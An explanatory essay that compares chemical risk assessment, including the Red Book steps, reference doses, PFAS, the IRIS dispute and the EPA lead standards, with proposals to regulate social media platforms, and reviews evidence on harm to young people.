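# Whether social media platforms can be regulated as hazards in the way chemicals are

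## What the comparison between chemicals and platforms claims

Governments regulate a chemical by finding out what harm it can do, at what dose, and how much of it reaches people. They then decide whether to restrict, label or ban it. Some researchers, public health writers and legislators now want something similar for social media platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. But the two kinds of harm come about differently. A solvent does toxic harm, which means it acts on the body physically or chemically. The harms alleged against platforms are mostly behavioural, arising from what people see, feel and do, such as compulsive use or lost sleep. The dispute already has financial consequences for companies. In March 2026, according to *To Fix Social Media, Make Companies Pay the Price of Compulsive Use* (2026), the first verdict in a California test trial obliged Meta and YouTube to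 pay one plaintiff a combined $6 million.

### Hazard, risk and the four steps

A hazard is something's capacity to cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Risk is the probability and severity of harm at people's actual level of exposure. EUFIC's *Hazard vs. Risk* (2024), a leaflet from a European food information body, explains the difference with the example of a pedestrian crossing a road, where cars are the hazard. The risk of an accident is high on a highway and low on a country road, though a car can do the same damage on either. A footbridge over the highway would reduce the risk without changing the hazard.

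The procedure that American agencies use to estimate the risk a hazard poses took its present shape in 1983. Earlier regulators had worried mainly about acute poisoning. They ran short animal tests, found a dose with no observed effect and applied a safety factor to set a permissible human exposure. In the 1970s their attention moved to cancer and other slow diseases, for which nobody could show that any dose above zero was harmless. Instruments were also detecting chemicals at lower concentrations, so more chemicals came under suspicion. In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Miranda Bogen (2026) describes how agencies drew very different risk estimates from the same studies because they extrapolated differently, and were then sued by both industry and public interest groups.

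Congress asked for a study of the problem. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which people in the field call the Red Book. Its committee divided risk assessment into four steps:

1. Hazard identification asks whether exposure to an agent can raise the incidence of a health condition. In theory the answer is yes or no. In practice few chemicals have conclusive human data, so assessors often ask whether the agent causes cancer in test animals.
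2. Dose-response assessment asks how the incidence changes with the dose. It usually takes two leaps, from the high doses of an experiment to the low doses of ordinary life, and from animals to humans.
3. Exposure assessment asks how intensely, how often and for how long people meet the agent, and which people they are.
4. Risk characterisation combines the dose-response relationship with the exposure to estimate how many people will fall ill, and states how uncertain that estimate is.

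Some invented figures show how the steps fit together. Suppose a solvent gives cancer to one extra person in 10,000 at the dose that factory workers breathe, and 50,000 workers breathe it. The characterisation is then five extra cases, plus the uncertainty in the one-in-10,000 estimate. Bogen points out that such estimates can differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether the assessor assumes that harm falls in a straight line to zero dose or that there is a threshold below which no harm occurs.

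Deciding what to do about the five cases is a separate activity, which the National Research Council committee called risk management. It involves choosing among regulatory options in light of cost, engineering and politics, and making value judgments about how much risk is acceptable. The committee wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking and in their written assessments, so that a political choice could not pass for a scientific finding. It did not want to put them in separate organisations, because it thought the main problem was a lack of data, which reorganising would not fix. Europe has gone further and divided the work between institutions. EUFIC's *What are food safety risk assessments and why are they used?* explains that the European Food Safety Authority assesses risks, while the European Commission, the member states and the European Parliament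 set the law.

The committee also recognized that the assessment itself involves policy. When data run out, someone has to choose an assumption, and the committee called these choices "risk assessment policy". This part of the 1983 scheme matters most for platforms, because data on them run out early.

### What a platform does

On a large platform, a recommender system chooses and orders the posts in each user's feed. Laura Edelson and co-authors, in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, break the process into three stages. The system first selects an inventory of posts the user might see, some from accounts they follow and some from strangers. It then gives each post a score. Finally, it assembles the feed, mostly in order of score, adjusting for variety and inserting advertisements.

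Scoring is the heart of it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, explains that the core of nearly every such system is a prediction of engagement: how likely this user is to click, like, comment, share or keep watching. The documentation that X, formerly Twitter, published with its feed code in 2026 describes a score of just this kind, a weighted combination of predicted probabilities. In symbols,

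$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the predicted probability that the user will take action $a$ on seeing the post, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives to that action.

Platforms optimize for engagement, rather than something closer to what users would want on reflection, partly for commercial reasons. Edelson and colleagues note that companies tune their feeds to measures such as session length and return visits per day because these stand for the attention they sell to advertisers. Narayanan adds a technical reason. Nobody has a good way to connect a single choice of post to a user's satisfaction a year later, whereas platforms can record a click or a swipe immediately for every post. Engagement is a proxy, and the measure a platform chooses affects which content spreads. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading thumbnails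 became widespread. The company then switched to expected watch time.

The feed reaches the user through design features, which can be described separately from the posts. Infinite scroll and autoplay remove the points where a person might naturally stop, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, which compares irregularly timed notifications to slot machine payouts. The features and the recommender also affect each other. TikTok shows one video at a time and waits for a swipe, so the system can measure exactly how long each user was willing to watch.

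All this makes it hard to say what causes an effect. People argue over whether Twitter's users were too negative or its algorithm rewarded negativity, but Narayanan thinks this is the wrong question because users and the algorithm produce the effect together. Small changes can also have disproportionate effects. In Narayanan's simplified simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting the chance that a user would see the post by 10 per cent barely changed its reach, while cutting it by 20 per cent reduced its reach tenfold.

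### Who draws the comparison, and why

The most developed version of the comparison is in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), by Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias, who runs a technology research lab at Cornell. The paper begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London inquest attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content". At the time, scientists were still debating whether and how such technologies cause harm.

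They examine how an industry can profit from that gap. In the University of Cambridge's account of the paper, Matias compares technology executives with the oil and chemical companies that used the slow pace of science to deflect responsibility. The paper describes a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research, so the work falls to outside scientists who lack the money and data to do it. Good causal evidence then arrives late or never, regulators hesitate without it, and the companies have even less reason to pay for research.

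The two authors mostly borrow ways to organise evidence from chemical regulation. They propose public registries of harm, modelled on schemes through which people report polluted waterways, and ranked lists of hazards like those that steer manufacturers towards safer chemicals. They also propose "minimum viable evidence", under which others need less evidence to start testing remedies if a company withholds safety information. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, an article about these proposals, explains how the ranked list would work. Harms that would be serious if real would go on the list, then move up, down or off it as evidence came in. None of these proposals requires a feed to act on people the way a toxin does, and they would be just as sensible if the harms turned out to be entirely social.

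Public health writers tend to compare platforms to pollution, and they use the comparison to argue for acting early. In *From polluted water to polluted feeds* (2026), Purba, a public health researcher in London, recalls the Great Stink of 1858, when the smell of the Thames drove Parliament to rebuild London's sewers, and calls for independent regulation and access to platform data. Purba treats content as the pollutant, above all material that makes violence among young people look normal, but concedes that the comparison "is not exact". The blog series chapter *Regulation Works* instead treats the platform's pursuit of engagement as the pollutant and compares it with leaded petrol. It argues that no single recommendation causes a massacre, just as no single tank of fuel measurably injured a child. This fairly describes why blame is hard to assign, but it is weaker evidence that the harm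 exists, because researchers established what lead does to children by measuring it, while the chapter simply asserts that feeds produce depression and radicalisation.

Bogen, who writes about AI policy, extends the comparison to AI systems, using the example of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at the manufacturer DuPont linked low doses to enlarged livers in rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public science took decades to catch up. Bogen expects some AI harms to build up unnoticed in the same way. For example, a hiring system that always ranks one sort of applicant slightly lower may do as much damage as one that rejects them outright, but people can see only the outright rejections. The Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025) had drawn the parallel with PFAS a year earlier, with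 a lawyer who fought the makers of the chemicals.

Bogen warns about risk assessment as much as he recommends it, because whoever sets the default assumptions largely determines the result. He gives a recent example from US radiation protection, which has long assumed that any dose, however small, adds some cancer risk. In May 2025 a presidential order told the nuclear regulator to reconsider that assumption and adopt thresholds, though there was no new evidence for the change. Bogen also cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who thought that ever finer quantification could become a permanent excuse for delay. He acknowledges two problems with the comparison. The set of chemicals to regulate is more or less finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a minor tweak can change how safe one of them is. Limits on systems that produce information also raise questions of free expression that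 limits on industrial chemicals do not.

### Three claims in one

People who make the comparison usually assert several things at once, and the arguments for them are quite different.

One claim is that platforms are hazards, meaning that they have the capacity to cause harm. This could be true even if most users are never harmed. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Consultation on "Growing up in the online world"* (2026), a letter to British ministers, calls the evidence of harm to individuals "consistent, strong" but concedes that the evidence for young people as a population is less clear. In the 1983 terms, the committee is confident about the hazard but much less confident about the risk.

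A second claim is that researchers can measure the harms of platforms as they measure those of chemicals. This requires a dose, a response, and a relation between the two that stays stable long enough to be useful. Feeds differ from user to user, unlike a chemical such as benzene, which is the same substance in every factory. Matias observes in the University of Cambridge account that the product may also change weekly, so a study can be out of date before anyone publishes it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) treats platforms as complex systems and says researchers have not reached consensus on their causal effects. Edelson and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies can collect meaningful data on outcomes. A law could fix that problem of access, but it would not make users' feeds the same.

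Another claim is that the same legal tools would work for platforms: safety tests before launch, warnings, limits, bans and liability. The Commons committee says this explicitly, though its model is toys and domestic appliances rather than chemicals, and it says that a platform should show that any new feature meets safety standards before release. Supporters of this approach need not think that online services are bad in themselves. The UK's Faculty of Public Health denies that they are inherently harmful to children but backs age-based restrictions as a precaution, which it might relax if companies could prove that they had dealt with the harms.

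Even for chemicals, the legal claim does not depend entirely on the claim about measurement. The National Research Council committee allowed that an agency might regulate on hazard identification alone. For example, the Delaney Clause, an American law of 1958, barred regulators from approving a food additive if it caused cancer in humans or animals at any dose. So if researchers found no dose-response relationship for Instagram, that would rule out some chemical-style controls, especially numerical limits, but not others. Conversely, even if researchers measured the harm perfectly, a ban might still fail because a feed carries speech.

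Opponents reply that user and platform produce the harm together, so it is not inherent in the product. They add that the harm depends on psychology, which varies between people far more than physiology does. Howell (2026) therefore concludes in *Regulating Social Media Safety* that rules placing the whole duty on the producer suit toys but not platforms, and that responsibility should be shared.

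## How a chemical's harm is established and turned into a limit

Regulators calculate a chemical limit by combining measurements with conventions. For some heavily regulated substances, the main evidence comes from outside the laboratory. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, based its current limit for lead in outdoor air mainly on observational studies of children's IQ scores.

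### Tests on animals and cells

Most of what regulators know about a new chemical comes from tests on animals and cells. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes standard test protocols, and its member countries accept each other's results if the laboratory has followed the protocols. In the 90-day feeding study, technicians give rats at least three doses, with at least ten males and ten females at each dose and in an untreated control group. They weigh the animals, test their blood and afterwards examine the organs under a microscope. A cancer study lasts about two years and needs at least 50 animals of each sex per dose.

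Cell tests are quicker. In the Ames test, a laboratory puts bacteria that cannot make the amino acid histidine on a plate that contains almost none. Only bacteria that regain this ability through a mutation can multiply there. If more colonies grow when the chemical is added, the chemical causes mutations and may therefore cause cancer.

The great advantage of an animal experiment is that the researcher decides which animals get the dose. The rats come from one strain and live in identical cages, so if the dosed rats have damaged livers, there are few other explanations. But rats can respond differently from people, and each experiment uses few of them. A cancer that struck one animal in 1,000 would probably not appear in a group of 50. Toxicologists therefore use doses far higher than people encounter, to make rare effects common enough to see, and then have to infer the effects of lower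 doses.

American regulators are trying to rely less on animal testing. In June 2026, EPA added 13 methods to its list of alternatives that require no new vertebrate testing, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review of the Toxic Substances Control Act. The agency has made little recent use of its power under that law to require tests, and has issued no test orders since October 2024.

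### Evidence from people

Researchers may not deliberately give people a suspected poison, so human evidence comes mostly from people who were already exposed at work, through their water or in an accident. An epidemiologist might follow factory workers for decades, or compare sick people with healthy ones and ask about their past exposures. The groups being compared may also differ in other ways that affect health, a problem called confounding. For example, families who live beside a smelter are often poor, and poverty damages health too. Sometimes the illness leads to the exposure, which is called reverse causation.

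*Looking inside the black box*, by Elagali, Drummond and colleagues, describes further difficulties in establishing harm from the chemicals in plastics. Cancer or infertility may appear many years after exposure. People carry many of these chemicals at once, and the levels tend to rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which one does the damage. Researchers also mostly study substances they already suspect or can measure. The effects they find are usually small.

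Their remedy is to combine studies with unrelated weaknesses. They give the example of bisphenol A, or BPA, an ingredient of some plastics. In one study of children, among boys with low activity of the enzyme aromatase, those whose mothers had higher BPA exposure in pregnancy had six times the risk of an autism diagnosis by age nine. Mice exposed to BPA behaved in similar ways, and the chemical suppressed aromatase in nerve cells in a dish. The sixfold figure applies only to a subgroup of boys and needs to be replicated in other groups of children, but the mouse and cell results supply a mechanism that the human data alone could not.

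In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who with Richard Doll had linked smoking to lung cancer, gave a lecture on how to judge whether an association is causal. He proposed looking at it from nine viewpoints:

1. Strength: how much more common is the disease among exposed people? Smokers died of lung cancer at nine or ten times the rate of non-smokers.
2. Consistency: do different researchers, in different places, find the same thing?
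3. Specificity: does the exposure go with one particular disease in one particular group?
4. Temporality: did the exposure come before the disease?
5. Biological gradient: does more exposure go with more disease? This is the dose-response relationship.
6. Plausibility: does biology offer a mechanism?
7. Coherence: does a causal reading fit what else is known about the disease?
8. Experiment: does the disease become rarer when someone removes the exposure?
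9. Analogy: has something similar had a similar effect? After thalidomide, Hill thought, doctors should accept slighter evidence against another drug taken in pregnancy.

Hill said that none of his nine viewpoints could settle whether an association was causal and that none was indispensable, so he did not mean them as a pass-or-fail test. Elagali and colleagues treat strength of association as the primary consideration, which puts small effects at a disadvantage. Hill also put strength first, but he warned against dismissing a cause merely because the association looked slight.

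He ended by arguing that the evidence needed before acting depends on what people would lose if the action turned out to be wrong. Relatively slight evidence would justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence would justify replacing a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar that they liked.

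### From a study to a number

To set a limit, an assessor starts from a dose in a study, called the point of departure. Suppose researchers give four groups of 20 rats each a solvent at 0, 10, 50 and 250 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and find liver damage in 1, 1, 8 and 16 rats, respectively. The no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, is the highest dose without a significant increase in damage over the controls, which here is 10 mg/kg a day.

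The NOAEL depends heavily on how good the study was. With five rats in each group, the same rates of damage would produce two damaged livers at 50 mg/kg and none among the controls. That difference could easily be chance, so the NOAEL would be 50 mg/kg and the eventual limit would be five times as high. Under this rule, a company that pays for its own tests gains nothing from a bigger study.

Many agencies now prefer the benchmark dose, which avoids the problem. The assessor fits a curve to all the results and chooses a modest response, often an extra 10 per cent of animals affected. The curve gives the dose that would produce that response, and the assessor uses the lower end of its confidence interval as the point of departure. A small study has a wide interval, so its point of departure is lower. The assessor still has to choose the size of the response and the shape of the curve.

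The limit itself, for harms other than cancer, is usually a reference dose:

$$\text{reference dose} = \frac{\text{point of departure}}{\text{product of the uncertainty factors}}$$

An uncertainty factor is a number that allows for something unknown. The usual two are 10 in case humans are more sensitive than the test animals, and 10 in case some humans are more sensitive than others. For the invented solvent,

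$$\frac{10 \text{ mg/kg a day}}{10 \times 10} = 0.1 \text{ mg/kg a day}$$

or 7 mg a day for an adult of 70 kg. If the only study lasted 90 days, an assessor might add another factor of 10 for the step to a lifetime of exposure, and the limit would fall to 0.01 mg/kg.

Nobody measured these tenfold factors for the solvent. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed the hundredfold margin in 1954 as a reasonable allowance. EPA therefore describes a reference dose as an estimate, which could be off by perhaps a factor of ten, of a daily dose "likely to be without an appreciable risk" over a lifetime. A higher dose does not necessarily make people ill.

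### Where judgement enters

Dividing by uncertainty factors makes sense if there is a threshold. For many carcinogens, regulators instead assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose. If the benchmark dose, at which an extra 10% of animals develop tumours, is 10 mg/kg a day, then 0.1 mg/kg a day would cause cancer in one in 1,000. Reducing the risk to one in a million, a common regulatory target, would require a limit of 0.0001 mg/kg a day. That is a thousand times lower than the 0.1 mg/kg limit that uncertainty factors would give from the same benchmark dose.

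Experiments can hardly show which of the two assumptions is right, because the disagreement is about risks too small to observe. In the 1970s, an American government laboratory used about 24,000 mice to study a single carcinogen, and even that study aimed only to detect a tumour rate of 1 per cent. Radiation regulators have faced the same problem. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions in 2021 to abandon the linear model. The petitions drew on the idea that small doses of radiation may be beneficial.

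Some chemicals may not follow either curve. Elagali and colleagues note that substances which interfere with hormones often have non-linear effects, and that very low exposure in the womb or early childhood may raise the risk of disease much later. If so, an experiment at high doses can miss the harm. Competent assessors can also reach very different limits for the same chemical, as they did for BPA. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, largely because of effects on immune cells in mice. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reviewed the same literature, doubted that those effects amounted to harm, and proposed a limit a thousand times higher.

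Mixtures raise another difficulty, since nearly all testing is of one substance at a time. A common shortcut is to divide the exposure to each chemical by its reference dose and add up the results:

$$\text{hazard index} = \sum_i \frac{\text{exposure}_i}{\text{reference dose}_i}$$

Three chemicals, each at half its reference dose, add up to 1.5. The total is over 1, which gives the assessor reason to worry even though each chemical alone would pass. The assessor is assuming that the chemicals' effects add up, but chemicals can also strengthen or weaken one another. Elagali and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on a statistical method for determining which happens.

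Regulators commonly assume by default that tumours in rats predict tumours in people, but evidence about how a chemical causes the tumours can override that assumption. Limonene, a substance in orange peel, causes kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that humans do not make, and in 1991 EPA decided to disregard tumours that arise this way. For most chemicals, nobody has done the research on mechanism, so the default still applies.

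### PFAS and evidence that came late

All of this depends on assessors being able to see the studies. With PFAS they could not, because DuPont had suppressed its findings in rats. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* reports that the company later found signs of birth defects and prostate cancer and kept those quiet too.

Large-scale public evidence on PFOA, one of the PFAS, came from a lawsuit. Residents near a DuPont plant in West Virginia sued in 2001, and the settlement paid for a health survey of about 69,000 people and a panel of three independent epidemiologists. By 2012, half a century after DuPont's first findings in rats, the panel had reported a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. When EPA set national drinking-water limits for PFAS in 2024, it based its reference dose for PFOA on studies of people, which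 had found weaker responses to vaccines, lower birth weight and higher cholesterol.

EPA plans to rescind some of those limits, its drinking-water rules for four PFAS, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA releases 2026 regulatory agenda* (2026). EPA had already decided to withdraw its rule for one PFAS, PFNA. ProPublica reports that EPA scientists completed an assessment of PFNA in April 2025, which the administration has refused to publish. In a letter released by Rep. Pingree's office, members of Congress said they thought the timing was "more than coincidence". They inferred this from the sequence of events and from industry's objections to PFAS rules.

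### The dispute over IRIS

The scientists who assessed PFNA worked for the Integrated Risk Information System, or IRIS. EPA created the programme in 1985 so that its offices would stop using different toxicity figures for the same chemical. IRIS covered hazard identification and dose-response, the first half of the four-step procedure, and left exposure and the final estimate of risk to the offices that write regulations. It produced more than 500 assessments. American states rely on them to set their own limits, and so do countries that cannot afford to do their own assessments.

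On 27 April 2026 EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, in effect ended the IRIS programme. In *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, Fotouhi (2026) told the regulatory offices to make their own toxicity assessments from now on and to review past decisions that used IRIS values. EPA will keep the old IRIS assessments online with a disclaimer. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that state and Tribal programmes must now decide whether to keep standards based on IRIS values or work out their own.

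Fotouhi's main argument is that combining several cautious assumptions can make a limit far too strict, and the arithmetic is sound. If an assessor applies three factors of 10 where factors of 3 would have been enough, the limit is about 37 times too strict (1,000 ÷ 27), though no single factor looks extreme. Fotouhi gives the example of ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment. Critics say IRIS set a value for it at least 10,000 times below the level that occurs naturally in the body.

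This example is weaker than it sounds. The two modelling choices that Fotouhi identifies as sources of error, the curve and the use of an upper confidence limit, account for at most a factor of five. A substance that the body makes can still be harmful, and IRIS was estimating the extra cancers from exposure beyond the natural level. That level is a good reason to check the model, but it does not establish the correct risk estimate. ProPublica points out that Fotouhi, as a lawyer in private practice, had represented Medline, a company that uses ethylene oxide. EPA replied that Fotouhi has met all ethics obligations, and that any change to a permit or standard must still go through a process with public participation.

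The National Association of Manufacturers welcomes the decision in *In NAM-Supported Move, EPA Closes Chemical Risk Assessment Office*. Former agency staff, in the Environmental Protection Network's *Former EPA Officials Warn EPA Directive Will Leave Communities Less Protected*, expect weaker protection from toxic chemicals. The critics' most substantial concern is independence. EPA used to keep IRIS apart from the offices that write rules, so that the people who estimated a chemical's toxicity did not have to defend the resulting regulation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us*, the research office that housed IRIS has been replaced by one inside the Administrator's office, where political appointees must approve new projects.

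IRIS did have faults. The National Academies of Sciences criticised the organisation, length and clarity of its reviews more than a decade ago, though they later found significant progress. Fotouhi is also right that EPA's pesticide office has long done its own assessments competently, using the large data sets that companies must submit. In *Adios, IRIS*, Goldhaber thinks the change may bring flexibility and more up-to-date science, but the offices may start to contradict each other again, which IRIS was meant to prevent.

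### The case of lead

Large doses of lead cause convulsions, coma and death, which nobody disputes is toxic harm, but there was a dispute about lead's effects on children who seemed well. When EPA set its first air standard for lead in October 1978, it was mainly trying to prevent changes in children's blood chemistry. It wanted their average blood lead to be no higher than 15 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) and attributed 12 of those to food, water and other sources, which left 3 for air. The agency assumed that each microgram of lead in a cubic metre of air adds 2 µg/dL to the blood, so it divided 3 by 2 to get a limit of 1.5 µg/m³.

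Five months later Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. Blood shows only recent exposure to lead, but milk teeth accumulate it over years, so they collected teeth from more than 2,000 children. They gave psychological tests to 58 children with high lead in their teeth and 100 with low lead. The high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ after adjustment for factors such as the mother's education and the parents' IQ. It also did worse on tests of attention and speech processing. Teachers who did not know the lead results rated all the children's classroom behaviour. The more lead a child had, the more likely the teacher was to report distractibility, disorganisation and trouble following instructions.

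The psychologist Claire Ernhart argued that Needleman had not controlled properly for confounders in the study, including the children's ages, and had tested so many outcomes that some were bound to look significant. In 1983 an expert panel convened by EPA concluded that the results as published neither supported nor refuted the hypothesis. Needleman reanalysed the data and the association remained. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct. Lead companies had hired both women as expert witnesses. A hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh cleared Needleman of misconduct in 1992 but faulted his account of how he had selected the children.

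By then the argument rested on several studies. Researchers in Boston, Cincinnati, Cleveland, Mexico City, Kosovo and the Australian smelter town of Port Pirie had enrolled children at birth or in infancy, measured their blood lead repeatedly and tested them years later. The lead measurements came before the tests, which dealt with temporality. Studying children in such different places helped with confounding. Most of the Boston families, for instance, were middle-class, so poverty could not easily explain the result there.

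Doubts persisted. In 1994 Stuart Pocock and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and found that a doubling of blood lead from 10 to 20 µg/dL was associated with a loss of one to two IQ points. They thought lead might well be the cause, but listed other possible explanations: selective publication, poor adjustment for confounders, biased recruitment, and the possibility that less able children put more leaded dust and paint in their mouths.

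In 2005, Bruce Lanphear and colleagues, including Needleman, pooled the original data on 1,333 children from seven of the long-term studies. They adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, birth weight and the quality of the home environment. IQ fell by 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL, by another 1.9 from 10 to 20, and by 1.1 from 20 to 30. The first few micrograms therefore seemed to do the most damage per microgram, whereas a threshold would mean they did little or none. Teresa Bowers and Barbara Beck objected in 2006 that a curve of this shape can be a statistical artefact, because blood lead is highly skewed across a population while IQ scores are not. Kenny Crump and colleagues reanalysed the pooled data in 2013, corrected some errors in it, and still found an association between lead and lower IQ at low levels.

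Deborah Rice gave monkeys lead from birth, at doses that kept their blood lead at roughly 11 to 13 µg/dL, and they were slower than untreated monkeys to adjust when the rewarded choice was switched. Because Rice had assigned the doses and monkeys have no social class, class could not explain the difference, as it might have in the observational studies. In 2001 Walter Rogan and colleagues reported a trial of 780 toddlers with raised blood lead, half of whom had received a drug that removes lead from the body. The drug lowered their blood lead, however, without improving their test scores. Lead may do permanent damage early on, or the drug may have removed too little. The trial did not refute the harm, but it was the only randomised test on children's IQ of Hill's eighth viewpoint, whether removing the exposure helps, and it gave no support.

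### Working the 2008 air standard

Thirty years after the first standard, EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2008) cut the limit tenfold, to 0.15 µg/m³. The agency estimated how many IQ points children would lose if they lived where the air was exactly at the limit, and did not use a NOAEL or any uncertainty factors.

One was the air-to-blood ratio. EPA had concluded that the 1978 ratio of 1:2 was much too low, partly because lead from the air also reaches children through dust, soil and food. It took 1:5 to 1:10 as the plausible range and 1:7 as a central value. At 1:7, each µg/m³ of lead in the air adds about 7 µg/dL of lead to the blood.

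The other was the number of IQ points lost per µg/dL of blood lead. Because the loss seemed steepest at low levels, EPA wanted studies of children with as little lead as American children had by then, an average of 1.8 µg/dL. No study had an average that low, so EPA used the four analyses that came closest, with averages from 2.9 to 3.8 µg/dL. They gave losses of 1.56, 1.71, 1.79 and 2.94 points per µg/dL, with a median of 1.75. The four are not fully independent, because the highest figure comes from Lanphear's pooled analysis, which includes the Boston and Rochester children whose data at different ages produced two of the other figures.

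Multiplying these together gives

$$0.15 \times 7 \times 1.75 = 1.84 \approx 1.8 \text{ IQ points}$$

which matches the figure in the rule. With the lowest and highest of the four slopes, the estimate runs from 1.6 to 3.1. EPA repeated the calculation for other limits and other ratios:

| Limit (µg/m³) | IQ points lost at 1:10 | at 1:7 | at 1:5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.15 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
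| 0.10 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

To choose a row, EPA had to decide how large a loss to guard against, and it chose two points. It acknowledged that public health has no accepted guideline for this choice, and said it used a whole number because the inputs were uncertain. A two-point loss corresponds to a level of 2 ÷ (7 × 1.75), or 0.16, just above the limit EPA set. The agency insisted that it was not declaring a two-point loss acceptable. The figure is an average for the children who live near sources of lead and breathe the most of it, and EPA expected most other children to lose less.

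Different choices would have changed the limit. EPA's scientific advisers preferred a ratio of 1:9 or 1:10, and at 1:10 the same two-point target gives about 0.11 µg/m³. Industry groups wanted EPA to use the flatter slopes from studies of children with more lead in their blood, which would have allowed a higher limit. The Clean Air Act also requires "an adequate margin of safety". EPA said its choices in setting the limit already allowed for this, so there is no separate safety factor to dispute. EPA could not consider the cost to industry because the Supreme Court had ruled that the Act forbids it.

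A federal court upheld the standard in May 2010, according to EPA, and the agency kept it unchanged after its *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead* (2016). The Act requires a review every five years, so the next one is well overdue. EPA finished the scientific assessment for it in February 2024, but its tracking page, *Lead (Pb) Standards*, listed no proposed rule as of October 2025. Environmental groups would normally sue to force the agency to finish. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) reports that no suit over lead was pending as of April, and that these groups have held off suing over air standards in general because they expect to dislike the result.

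The limit of 0.15 µg/m³ therefore remains in force. On 16 July EPA (2026) declared that part of Canton, Ohio, now meets it. A monitor there, beside a plant that made leaded steel, had recorded lead above the limit between 2019 and 2021. The owner announced the plant's closure in 2023, and the monitor was reading 0.00 by the end of 2024.

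## What studies of social media have found about harm

Researchers who study social media mostly rely on teenagers' own reports of how long they spend on it and how they have been feeling, whereas Needleman could measure a child's exposure to lead from a milk tooth. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health* (Holly, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026) covers 226 papers on young people's technology use, published between 2020 and 2024. Of the 163 that reported a single study, 107 were based on questioning participants only once and 37 on following them over time. Technology use was linked to worse mental health more often than to better, but the results conflicted.

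### Harm to individuals and harm on average

*Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026) summarises a review by 14 academics for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It distinguishes grave harm to particular children, such as sexual exploitation or death, from the average effect on all children. Public debate tends to confuse the two. The full report, *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025), deals almost entirely with averages, and the academics warn readers not to apply its recommendations to individual cases.

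Harm to particular users and average effects across all users call for different evidence. When a blackmailer uses Snapchat to extort money from a boy over an intimate photograph, the platform's connection to the harm is clear without a cohort study. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* quotes a member of Snap's safety team who put user reports of such blackmail at around 10,000 a month and thought these were a small fraction of the total. To learn whether Snapchat makes teenagers more depressed on average, a researcher has to compare its users with similar people who do not use it. That comparison could show no average increase in depression even while thousands of boys are being blackmailed, because they are few among many millions of users or because other users benefit.

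After Babel is the newsletter of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blames phones and social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health. Haidt and his co-authors draw a similar distinction between whether the product is safe and whether it harms whole populations, but they think the individual harms are common enough to answer both questions. In an internal Instagram survey by Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer, 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. After Babel extrapolates this to 5.7 million American adolescents a week. That figure would require 44 million adolescents on Instagram, which is roughly the number of Americans aged 10 to 19. About six in ten American 13- to 17-year-olds use it, or some 13 million, so a fairer though still large estimate is 1.7 million.

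### Surveys and cohort studies

In 2019, Yvonne Kelly and colleagues published one of the most quoted surveys, based on the answers of 10,904 British 14-year-olds in the Millennium Cohort Study. Depression, by the study's criteria, was about twice as common among those who reported at least five hours a day on social media as among those who reported less than one. Among girls, it was 2.65 times as common.

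In 2019 the Oxford psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. They found that the use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues object that such analyses group social media with other uses of technology, such as email, or teenage girls with everyone else, when these should be analysed separately.

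A doubled risk and a tiny share of explained variation can describe the same data. If hours of use and symptoms both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.1, use explains 1 per cent of the variation in symptoms, which is the square of the correlation. If 10 per cent of all teenagers then exceed a clinical cut-off for symptoms, about 13 per cent of the heaviest-using tenth will exceed it, against 7 per cent of the lightest-using tenth. Both a sceptic's figure of 1 per cent and Haidt's figure of nearly double the risk for heavy users would be accurate.

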